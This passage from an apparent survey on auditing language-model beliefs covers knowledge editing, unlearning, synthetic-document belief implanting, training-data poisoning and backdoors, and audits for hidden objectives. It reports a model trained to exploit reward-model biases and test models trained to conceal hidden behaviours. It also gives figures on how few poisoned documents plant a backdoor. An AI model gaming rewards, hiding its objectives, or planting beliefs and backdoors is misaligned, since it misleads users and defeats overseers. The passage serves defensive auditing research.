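| Which metro station is near it? | Bir-Hakeim | A station in Tokyo |
| How tall is it? | 330 metres | 330 metres |
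| What time zone is the Louvre in? | Central European Time | Central European Time |

One test is to change a model's belief about where the Eiffel Tower is from Paris to Tokyo. If its answers about the tower's time zone and station rest on that belief, they should change too. Its other answers should stay the same. Rome would be a worse choice than Tokyo because it shares a time zone with Paris, so the time zone answer would stay the same even if it rested on the tower's location.

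If the model still says the tower is on Paris time after the edit, it may have stored the time zone as a separate fact that didn't depend on the location. But the edit may also have changed only the answer to "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?", while the model still treats the tower as being in Paris in every other task. In that case the model's belief about the location didn't change, so the test can't show whether the time zone belief depends on it.

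### How far edits spread

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) gave the name "ripple effects" to the further changes that an edit should cause. In one of their examples, an edit gives the musician Prince a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then list Prince among Carminowe's siblings, and name Carminowe when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should still name Prince's mother correctly.

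The researchers counted only edits that had worked, and only test questions that relied on facts the model already knew. Even so, models with up to 20 billion weights averaged between 38% and 66% on these questions after being edited with three different methods. Edits to famous subjects, which have more related facts to update, spread especially badly. After edits with ROME, the method Meng and colleagues had used to change a model's belief about where the Eiffel Tower is, a 6-billion-weight model called GPT-J got 53.8% of logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for famous ones.

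Newer methods have not solved this. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for AlphaEdit, which limits each edit to changes that should leave a reference set of other facts untouched. In a test of 100 separate single edits to popular subjects, the edited models got 21% of logical consequences right. They correctly answered none of the questions that referred to the subject indirectly, as the question about Paisley Park Records does.

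These failures do not show that the conclusions were independent of the premises, because the edits usually changed the model's conclusion, though not to the correct one. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME on each of three models and found that the model had kept its original answer in only 20% to 27% of them. In the rest, it gave a non-answer such as "unknown" or generated something wrong.

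The models could also make many of these inferences when given the premise in a prompt. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, starting the question with "Imagine that" and the new fact scored 29 percentage points higher on average than editing the model with ROME. But supposing something is different from believing it, and Chalmers lists the two as separate attitudes. A prompt tests whether the model would infer the conclusion from the premise. Even if it would, its existing belief in the conclusion may rest on something else.

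### Deducing a deleted fact from the facts that remain

Unlearning studies instead delete a conclusion and check whether the remaining facts still imply it. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then tried to remove individual family relationships. One was that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, which follows from the facts that Xavier Ross is her husband and Wyatt's father.

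Let $K$ be the facts the model knew, $U$ the facts that unlearning removed, and $\Omega$ everything that follows from a set of facts under 48 rules about families. The researchers counted a fact $k$ as deeply unlearned only if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U)$$

For more than half of the facts, the researchers found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of other facts whose removal would block every deduction of that fact. They tested four unlearning methods on four models, and none both removed 80% of such a set and kept 80% of the model's other facts.

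In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied real facts, which often support one another less strictly. A model might lose the belief that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still believe that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. After making a model unlearn a fact, the researchers asked it about related facts, kept the ones it affirmed with enough confidence, and had a stronger language model judge whether the unlearned fact followed from them. They conclude that ordinary tests overestimate forgetting, and that even related facts the model holds weakly can undo the forgetting.

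However, the judge made the inference rather than the model. The results establish that the model still had support available for the deleted fact, but not whether its original belief rested on that support. The juror who trusted his horoscope also had good evidence available, but he didn't base his belief on it.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, developed a way to find what supports a model's belief and then remove that support. One path supporting the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings is that Arthur is the father of both. To find such paths, the researchers asked the model about related people and used the J-lens to find names that were present in its activations but missing from its replies. On Gemma4-31B, an open model from Google, adding the J-lens increased the number of verified paths for 100 target facts from 828 to 1,376, so an auditor who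 relied only on the model's replies would have missed many of them.

A path fails if any fact on it is missing, so the researchers could cut every path without deleting every fact. They chose the set $C$ with the lowest total cost,

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} u(t)$$

where $C$ must include at least one fact from each path and $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in the fact $t$. Suppose the model is 90% sure that Arthur is Ron's father and 80% sure that he is Ginny's, and 95% and 85% sure of the same two facts about their mother, Molly. The cheapest cut removes both facts about Ginny, at a cost of $0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65$.

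Their results for Gemma with gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the deleted facts less likely, show why cutting selectively matters:

| Facts deleted | Support broken | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Target only | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target and cheapest cut | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

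Deleting all the supporting facts earned a perfect score for broken support only because it wrecked the model.

Wang and colleagues always deleted the target fact, because they wanted the model to forget it. To find out what the belief rested on, an auditor would instead delete the supporting facts, leave the target alone, and measure whether the model became less confident in it. The auditor could use the same map of paths to guide that experiment.

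### Graphs of stated beliefs

A model can also describe the support for its own beliefs. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, built a system called REFLEX that assembles such descriptions into a graph:

1. It turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "Giraffes give live birth."
2. It has the model generate premises that would imply the statement, such as "Mammals give live birth" and "A giraffe is a mammal."
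3. It asks the model whether each premise is true and whether the premises together imply the statement, and records its confidence.
4. It repeats the process for each premise, down to a fixed depth.

The graphs averaged more than 350 statements and other nodes per question, and they often exposed contradictions. In one example, the model answered that giraffes and spiders both give live birth, and was more confident about spiders. REFLEX uses a separate program to resolve contradictions. The program assigns a penalty to reversing an answer or breaking a link, based on the model's confidence in that answer or link. It then selects the consistent set with the lowest total penalty, which in this case made the statement about spiders false. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points across three sets of questions without lowering overall accuracy.

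The resulting explanations are faithful to the combined system, because the program uses the links when it chooses an answer. They may not be faithful to the language model. REFLEX never changes the model's weights, and the model had already answered the question about giraffes before it generated any premises. Even if the model agrees that mammals give live birth and that this implies something about giraffes, its first answer may not have depended on either belief.

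An auditor could test whether a belief rests on a stated premise by editing that premise in the model. Suppose the marketing model cites toxicology trials as its reason for calling the pesticide safe. If the auditor makes it believe that those trials found nerve damage and it still calls the pesticide safe, then the trials were probably not its only reason, and may not have been a reason at all. The auditor should also edit relevant premises that the model did not mention, since it may have left out one that its belief depends on.

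### Suppressing the belief behind a wrong answer

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, went further than asking for reasons, by suppressing the reasons they found. They gave a model a question and its own wrong answer, with a gap between them for "the concise fact to solve the problem". Their search looked for the text $b$ that best filled the gap:

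$$b^* = \arg\max_b \; P(b \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, b)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y$ is the answer. The text has to be something the model would plausibly write after the question, and it has to make the answer likely.

In one case, when asked which animal has the best camouflage in the Sahara, OLMo 7B chose the gyrfalcon, an Arctic bird, over the horned viper. The search produced the claim that gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East and blend into the Sahara's sand. A data attribution method picked out a training text stating that deserts contain very little food, which does little to explain the mistake.

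The researchers then trained the models to make such false beliefs less likely and the beliefs behind correct answers more likely. Accuracy on new questions rose by 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points across three models and three sets of questions. OLMo's accuracy on the set that included the gyrfalcon question rose from 71.7% to 75.4%. Suppressing only the wrong answers lowered it to 65.8%, and suppressing training texts found by data attribution lowered it to 69.6%.

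The training suppressed the wrong answers as well as the false beliefs, and it reinforced the correct answers, so an answer could change even if the model had never used the belief. The results therefore don't establish that the false beliefs caused the wrong answers. The comparison with suppressing answers alone does suggest that the belief texts added something, but they might have helped simply because models generalize better from answers with explanations, a possibility Niwa and colleagues raise. A better control would be to suppress an equally plausible reason that the search had not chosen.

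Niwa and colleagues also found that only about 20% to 32% of the wording of these beliefs matched the models' training text. They infer that the models formed most of the beliefs by combining information. But an explanation invented on the spot would also overlap little with the training text, so this finding doesn't show whether a belief existed before the researchers asked for it.

### Implanting a premise with invented documents

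If ordinary edits often leave a premise half changed, the auditor needs a more thorough way to change it. Synthetic document fine-tuning, which Slocum and colleagues used to plant false claims, does this by training a model on many invented documents. They started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and ideas for each type, then wrote and revised the documents. The researchers mixed ordinary web pages into the training data because the trained model otherwise brought up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

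They compared training on documents with AlphaEdit and with prompts written to be as convincing as possible, using 24 false claims. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often changing one consequence of a claim but not others. Prompted models used the claims in practical tasks and estimates but often abandoned them when challenged. Models trained on documents did well both at using the claims and at keeping them when challenged, except with the least plausible claims. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

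This suggests that the editing methods cause much of the failure to spread, and that models' beliefs may depend on one another more than the ripple tests indicate. Variety in the documents mattered a lot, since training on paraphrases of the original description spread the belief less well.

Extending the model's reasoning did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs, whichever method the researchers used. They gave Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, up to about 1,200 tokens to reflect and prompted it to look for contradictions. In one case, its reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F.

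The implausible claims were less stable across tasks. The model with the altered law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. An auditor who used such a claim as a premise could get different results from different questions.

The evidence from the activations is harder to interpret. The stricter truth probe, which flagged most of the planted falsehoods, may have partly detected style, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. A claim can therefore produce different activations without the model disbelieving it.

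Support is also hard to test because the descriptions behind the documents included some of each claim's implications, so a model might have learned a conclusion directly instead of inferring it from the premise. An auditor could avoid this by leaving the conclusion out of the documents. For the pesticide, the documents could report that a trial found nerve damage without discussing whether the product is safe or whether workers need gloves. If the model then recommended gloves, it would have had to infer the need for them from the nerve damage.

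### Telling support from damage

The main difficulty with all these tests is that an edit can change a conclusion without changing its support. It may damage the model generally or disturb facts that happen to have similar representations. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed took the correct new value, but the edits also spoiled 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

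With editing this imprecise, a changed answer is weak evidence that one belief rests on another. Even if every dependent fact had changed in some way, a change would have been only about 1.5 times as likely for a dependent fact as for an independent one ($1/0.647$). The test is much stronger if the auditor predicts the specific new answer. General damage might stop a model from putting the Eiffel Tower on Paris time, but it is unlikely to make the model answer "Japan Standard Time". The auditor could then edit the tower's location to New York and check that the answer changes to Eastern Time.

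Control facts can help measure the damage, but only if the auditor chooses them well. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, found that an edit to one fact can disturb another on an entirely different subject. They predicted the size of the disturbance from how similar the model's activations for the two facts were before the edit:

$$\text{overlap}(i, j) = \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

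Here $h_i$ is the activation for fact $i$ at a middle layer, which the researchers chose using activation patching. Across three models and five editing methods, the overlap had rank correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the change in the model's output. The researchers picked their 1,000 pairs of facts to cover a wide range of disturbances, which may have made these correlations higher than for random pairs.

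The finding means that an easy control, such as checking that the model still knows the capital of Peru, may miss the damage. The auditor should instead edit other facts $Q_1, \dots, Q_m$ that overlap with the conclusion about as much as the premise does but give no reason to believe it. If $\Delta_P(C)$ is the fall in the log probability of the conclusion $C$ after an edit to the premise $P$, the part that suggests support is

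$$\Delta_P(C) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \Delta_{Q_j}(C)$$

Suppose changing the trial results lowers the log probability of "safe" by 2.0, while similar edits to facts about the pesticide's packaging and price lower it by 1.6 on average. Then only 0.4 of the drop is specific to the trials.

Another useful control is to run the test in reverse. When Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent to delete only the target facts from Qwen3.5-27B, the score for broken support rose to 0.80. This is more likely to be spillover from the deletion than evidence that the model believed Arthur was Ron's father because it believed Ron and Ginny were siblings. When they instead trained only a small set of added weights, the score was 0.11. If deleting either fact weakens the other equally, the auditor has shown that the two are associated, but not which one supports the other.

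A conclusion can also stay the same when the auditor changes a belief it rests on, because another belief is enough to support it (overdetermination). If the model also believes that regulators approved the pesticide, the auditor would have to remove that belief before changing the trial results.

A successful test on the Eiffel Tower has a second possible explanation. The original model might have recalled the tower's time zone directly, and the edit might have erased that memory, so the model had to infer the time zone from the new city. To check, the auditor could trace how the unedited model reaches its answer and look for a step through "Paris", like the step through "Texas" in the question about Dallas.

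## Auditing for beliefs planted through training data

An auditor who only checks a model's answers against the facts will miss planted claims that are true. The auditor will also miss planted claims that are too obscure to ask about or that nobody can verify yet, such as a promise that a new pesticide will not harm bees over twenty years.

Tracing could help with all three. If the auditor traces one odd answer to the manufacturer's pages, they know what else to ask about and what to remove before the next training run.

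A check of content can miss a lot, as a case from Australia shows. During the bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on these posts and asked them for summaries and public briefings about the fires. The models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

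Only seven of those 15 answers gave 183 arrests. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so an auditor who searched for "183" would have missed more than half of the answers. In a follow-up with specially written passages, models learned the false story from the phrase "arrests for arson" even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. Tian and Rizoiu did not try to trace the answers, but an auditor who traced one to the original posts would have seen both errors together.

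Knowing where a false belief came from also matters when correcting it. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and tested them with a game in which each model answered seven yes-or-no questions. Each question asked whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed program used the answers to pick one of eight cards. After further training on the true capitals, the models preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but the program picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. It picked the right card 88.4% of the time for models that had the same further training but had never learned the false capitals.

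That result comes from three runs of one model, in which false statements had replaced the true ones. When the false statements appeared alongside true ones, the model kept most of its accuracy. Still, the result is a reason for developers who can afford it to remove planted documents and retrain, rather than teach the model the right answer afterwards.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Planting something in a model may take very little text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt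 contains the trigger. Here the behaviour was writing gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Data attribution can easily miss so few documents. An auditor who scored a random thousandth of the training data would have a 78% chance of missing all of them ($0.999^{250} \approx 0.78$).

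These models learned a backdoor rather than a belief, though. They produced nonsense after a certain phrase and otherwise behaved normally, without coming to treat any proposition as true. A belief also often has to displace something the model already learned. The backdoor presumably didn't, because the clean text hadn't trained the model to respond to the trigger phrase in any particular way.

Planting a belief does seem to take more text than planting a backdoor. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 invented documents before a model accepted a false claim, which is 8 to 40 times the number for the backdoor, and more documents helped with the least plausible claims. The comparison is rough, because they further trained a finished model and used much more demanding tests. The number may be far lower for a claim that nothing else in the training data contradicts. Yu and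 colleagues taught a model made-up facts with as few as one document per fact. Claims about a new pesticide that only its manufacturer has written about are probably closer to that case than to the claim that cakes bake at 450°F.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. False facts may be more persistent. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training a model on text that did not mention the affected countries, the model gave the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

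### Repeating a false answer

Developers often update a finished model by training it on newly collected text, which is called continued pretraining. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied what happens when the new text keeps repeating a falsehood. They chose 52 facts and gave each a plausible wrong answer, such as the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest-running animal. They then wrote each wrong answer into imitation news stories, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other kinds of text, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights only on these texts.

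The share of texts with the wrong answer made a large difference:

| Texts giving the wrong answer | Model responses giving the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and about 64% at most |

The share of unclear responses stayed roughly the same, at 25% to 35%. So the models mostly swapped one answer for another and did not become less certain overall.

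The percentages in the table are shares of the texts about these 52 facts, so an attacker would not need to control half of the internet to reach 50%. A pesticide manufacturer might never produce half of what is written about the safety of a well-studied product, but it could plausibly produce 90% of what is written about a new one.

The researchers also measured how strongly a model preferred the right answer:

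$$\Delta LL = \log p(\text{right answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{question})$$

This usually stayed level for much of training and then changed abruptly. When every text gave the wrong answer, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps of four texts each, or roughly 77 texts per fact. That number is not a general threshold, because some facts shifted much more easily than others. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. Because the change was abrupt, an auditor who tested a model shortly beforehand could have found little wrong with it.

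Churina and colleagues used the logit lens to find where in the network the change appeared. This method applies the model's final output step to the activations at earlier layers, showing which answer would rank highest if the model stopped there. In a model with 36 layers, the wrong answer became dominant mainly from layer 25 onwards. On the cheetah question, "cheetah" ranked higher until about layer 28, after which the output shifted heavily to "tiger".

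The researchers suggest that the model still retrieves the right answer and loses it near the end. On average across all 52 questions, the lens showed the middle layers favouring neither answer by much, which is only weak evidence that the poisoned model still held the right answer there. The cheetah question is one of the clearer cases.

Their test of reversibility has a similar weakness. They copied activations from a clean version of the model into the poisoned one, just before it answered, and this restored the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases. The copying helped less the more strongly a model preferred the wrong answer, and it worked best in the last layers. By those layers, the clean model has nearly finished computing its answer, so copying its activations comes close to copying the answer itself. The test shows that the damage can be bypassed at that point, but not that the poisoned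 model kept the original belief or that a developer could repair the model without a clean copy.

Two of the findings could be useful in an audit. First, early in the poisoning, models gave fluent reasons for their new answers. One falsely explained that helium has the atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus". The model had learned the number from texts that simply repeated it, so its answer probably didn't depend on this explanation. Second, when the researchers asked the questions in Russian, the models gave more unclear answers and favored the planted ones less. An auditor could therefore look for claims that a model states firmly in one language but less clearly in another, although such a difference might also mean that the model knows less in the second language.

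### Finding the poisoned examples

Once an auditor has a suspicious answer, the next step is to find the documents behind it. The group that had earlier questioned whether influence functions work on language models proposed an alternative, called RepT. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, argue that gradients over billions of weights are too noisy, and that the effect of one example is spread too thinly among them. RepT uses the model's activations instead:

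1. Choose a layer. The researchers look for the layer whose activations differ most from those of the layer before it, or use the last layer if none stands out.
2. Record the activation at the last token of the prompt, $a_{\text{last}}$. This summarizes what the model has read.
3. Record the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer, $g_{\text{first}}$. This describes how the activation would have to change to make the answer more likely.
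4. Join the two lists of numbers into a signature, and compare the signature of each training example $z$ with that of the suspicious answer $q$:

$$\text{score}(z, q) = \cos\big([a_{\text{last}}(z);\, g_{\text{first}}(z)],\; [a_{\text{last}}(q);\, g_{\text{first}}(q)]\big)$$

A training example scores highly if the model processes its prompt in a similar way and its answer pulls the activations in a similar direction. The score does not estimate the effect of removing the example.

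Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on data that included known bad examples. In one task these were harmful answers. In another they were backdoored instructions, which began with the trigger "TY" and had answers with an altered sentiment. The third task used factual errors, such as giving the symbol for silver as Na, which is sodium, or replacing Canada with Korea. The table gives the share of the 100 highest-ranked examples that were among the bad ones, as a range across the three models:

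| Task | Bad examples in the data | RepT | Best of six gradient methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 98–100% | 43–56% |
| Backdoor | 5% | 100% | 5–10% |
| Silver as sodium | 10% | 94–98% | 39–53% |
| Canada as Korea | 10% | 88–92% | 34–45% |

On the backdoor task, the other methods did little better than picking examples at random. RepT was also much faster. After full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight model, it took 0.43 hours, while the fastest gradient method that could finish took 140 hours. RepT can also pick out individual words, and it correctly highlighted "Na" in the training examples about silver.

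Real poison would be much harder to find than the bad examples in these tests, which made up one in every ten or twenty. Suppose 250 documents are poisoned in a training set of 260 million, roughly the number used for the largest model of Souly and colleagues if documents average 1,000 tokens. A method that caught all 250 but wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000 would flag about 26,000 clean documents, so fewer than 1% of the flagged documents would be poisoned. At the same error rate, a test set of 5,000 examples would produce an average of about 0.5 false alarms.

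The bad examples were also easy to tell apart from the rest, because the clean data came from a random sample of general instructions, few of which were likely about silver. A search for the word "silver" might also have found them, but Li and colleagues compared RepT only with gradient methods. Real planted pages would be mixed in with thousands of honest ones on the same subject. If a trial report and a marketing page both answer the question "Is this pesticide safe?" with "Yes", their signatures could be almost identical, and RepT would have no obvious way to tell which one the model learned from.

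A manufacturer can make its planted pages harder to trace by adding more of them, because redundant sources can mask each other's influence. Auditors can address this by grouping documents by publisher or wording and testing each group as a whole. An auditor who finds one planted page could then use it to identify the rest.

### An audit with and without the training data

All these methods start from an answer the auditor already suspects. A more realistic test would give auditors a model without telling them what is wrong with it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

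Researchers first trained a model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The documents described biases these programs supposedly had, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it believed the documents and was acting on them.

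Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered that it was aiming for high scores from reward models. The fourth team, which could only send it prompts, did not discover this. The successful teams' techniques included searching the training data, examining internal features and trying to trick the model into revealing this aim.

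This is the most direct evidence that access helps, but it can't show how much of the help came from the training data, because the three teams with the data also had the weights, and only one team had neither. A cleaner design would include teams with the weights alone and teams with the data alone. The training documents also discussed the biases openly, so anyone who found them would immediately understand their purpose, whereas a planted page about a pesticide might look like ordinary farming advice.

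Training on invented documents may also have made this model unusually easy to audit. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, cites earlier findings that simple interpretability methods can reveal the fine-tuning data of some models trained on invented documents. Its own models often disclosed their hidden behaviours when asked directly, so the researchers trained them further not to.

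Auditors who have no suspicious answer to investigate might find one by training the model a little further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that finetuning a limited set of parameters on a small, fixed dataset can expose hidden behaviours. The auditor does not need to know the trigger, and the dataset does not have to closely resemble the behaviour. Nobody has yet shown how this method compares with other auditing methods. If it works on planted claims, it could supply the suspicious answers that data attribution starts from.

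### Documents that explain nothing to a reader

Suppose attribution works perfectly and identifies exactly the right documents. The auditor may still learn nothing from reading them. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
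2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student", typically another copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

A perfect attribution method would trace the student's answer to lists like "412, 533, 654", but this would not help anyone understand why the student likes cats.

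Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. According to the summary in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), if the student and teacher share their starting weights, one small enough training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about. Rewording is not a reliable defence either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that students still picked up the trait in many configurations after researchers paraphrased the prompts in the training data.

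Part of the signal can be simple number frequencies. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a teacher's replies. They then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order of the numbers. The new lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. So an explanation can lie in how often certain numbers appear across the whole dataset, and a ranked list of documents would not reveal it because no single document contains it.

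Researchers still disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and mostly vanished when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those used in training. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its replies before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of replies with matching instructions and 12.9% with no instructions. Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect when they trained all the weights. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, though it was usually much weaker than between copies of one model.

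Nief and colleagues mainly used chat models with 4 and 7 billion weights, while the full fine-tuning result from Tang and colleagues comes from a raw model with 160 million, so both groups could be right about the models they tested. In these experiments, the models picked up preferences, mostly for animals. The results do not show that number lists could carry a much more specific belief, such as that a particular pesticide is safe.

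Egan and colleagues offer a way to discover such a trait without reading the documents or knowing what to look for. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher, such as one of code and one of number lists, and record how the weights change each time. The skills involved vary from one dataset to another, but the teacher's trait should push the weights in much the same direction every time. Their estimate of that direction is

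$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Suppose four datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 2, 8 and 8 along the direction of a skill. The average change is five times larger for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives $1/0.01 = 100$ for the trait and $5/9 \approx 0.56$ for the skill, so the trait now dominates.

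The auditor can then exaggerate the change in this direction and see what the model talks about. In tests with animal preferences, the model began to mention the animal in reply to unrelated questions. The method always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so the auditor has to interpret the result. The method also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher. The auditor can assemble these only if the developer has recorded which model wrote which data. For this kind of influence, that record may be more informative than the text.

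### When the auditor doesn't have the data

Outside auditors can rarely use any of these methods in full, because most developers of commercial models publish neither the weights nor the training data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested a partial solution in which the auditor trains a substitute model on the same data and runs the attribution method on the substitute.

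To score the results, the researchers retrained the original model on 50 random subsets of the data and measured the rank correlation between the outputs that the attribution scores predicted and the actual outputs. With GPT-2 as the original and TRAK as the attribution method, the correlation was 0.169 when the substitute was another GPT-2, 0.165 when it had two thirds as many weights, and 0.104 when it had 3% as many. For an image model, a substitute with an identical design scored 0.324, one with a similar design but a quarter of the weights scored 0.284, and one with a different design scored as low as 0.052. Training the substitute to imitate the original's outputs made little difference.

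So an auditor who knows the general design of a model may not need its exact size. However, a correlation of 0.17 is low even for the best case, and these experiments used about 5,000 training examples each. Scores from a GPT-2 not yet trained on the data did slightly better, at 0.182. This is convenient for a developer choosing what to train on but less reassuring for an audit, because scores that hardly depend on the model's training may reflect the data more than the reasons this particular model believes something.

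The larger problem is that the substitute needs the original training data, which Zhang and colleagues assume the auditor has. They justify this assumption partly by citing new transparency rules, such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data. But attribution methods score documents, which a summary does not contain. The auditor of the marketing model could not learn from an entry for "publicly available web pages" whether the manufacturer's pages were included.

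## Auditing for answers changed by prompts, persuasion and retrieved text

An outside auditor can rarely search a model's training data, but can usually see and edit the text in a conversation. That text may include the user's messages, instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, and web pages the chatbot has looked up, or "retrieved". To test whether a retrieved page caused an answer, the auditor can delete the page and ask again.

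A cause in the model's context is much easier to find than one in its weights. An auditor can test exactly whether a retrieved page changed an answer by running the same model once more without the page, with no retraining.

### The removal test

Let $C$ be the text in the prompt, $q$ the question and $a$ the answer. The removal test measures how much a passage $d$ contributed to the answer:

$$E(d) = \log p(a \mid C, q) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus d, q)$$

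Here $C \setminus d$ is the prompt without the passage. A positive score means the passage made the answer more likely. This version keeps the original answer and recalculates its probability. In another version, the model writes a new answer and the auditor checks whether it means the same as the original.

Suppose a chatbot has no settled view of the pesticide and retrieves two documents. One summarizes toxicology trials, and the other is a manufacturer's page that looks like independent advice. Either is enough to convince it:

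| Documents in the prompt | Probability of "safe" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 |
| Trial summary only | 0.95 |
| Manufacturer's page only | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

Removing either document alone changes nothing, so both score zero. Removing both gives a score of $\log(0.95/0.20) \approx 1.56$. This is overdetermination again, but here the auditor can feasibly test combinations, since ten documents have 1,024 combinations and each takes one run.

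For longer prompts, *ContextCite* (2024) introduced a shortcut. It removes random combinations of passages, measures how likely the original response remains, and fits a simple formula to the results:

$$f(v) \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if passage $i$ stays in the prompt and 0 if it is removed, and $w_i$ is the passage's estimated influence. The method favours formulas that give most passages a weight of zero. If we fit the probabilities in the table directly, each document gets a weight of 0.375, the average of its effect when the other document is missing (0.75) and when the other is present (0). Random removal therefore detects both documents, which the one-at-a-time test misses.

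The advantage fades as more documents make the same claim. If each of ten documents is enough on its own, one of them matters only when the other nine are missing. With an even chance of removing each document, that happens once in 512 tries on average, and the weight falls to about 0.0015. An auditor who notices that several documents repeat a claim should remove them as a group.

Some tools skip the reruns and assume that a chatbot used whichever passages most resemble the question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Laws of Context Allocation* that such measures looked nearly perfect when the unused passages were about other subjects. When those passages were on the same topic but didn't contain an answer, keyword matching and a common measure of similarity in meaning did no better than chance, while the removal test did almost as well as before. A pesticide auditor would face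 the harder case, since a search for the product returns many pages about it.

Liu and colleagues also found that each passage's influence shrinks as the prompt gets longer. By their estimate, doubling the number of passages leaves each with about 62% of its earlier influence ($2^{-0.68}$). An auditor who counts a passage as influential only if its score exceeds a fixed threshold will therefore find fewer influential passages in long prompts, even if the passages together matter just as much.

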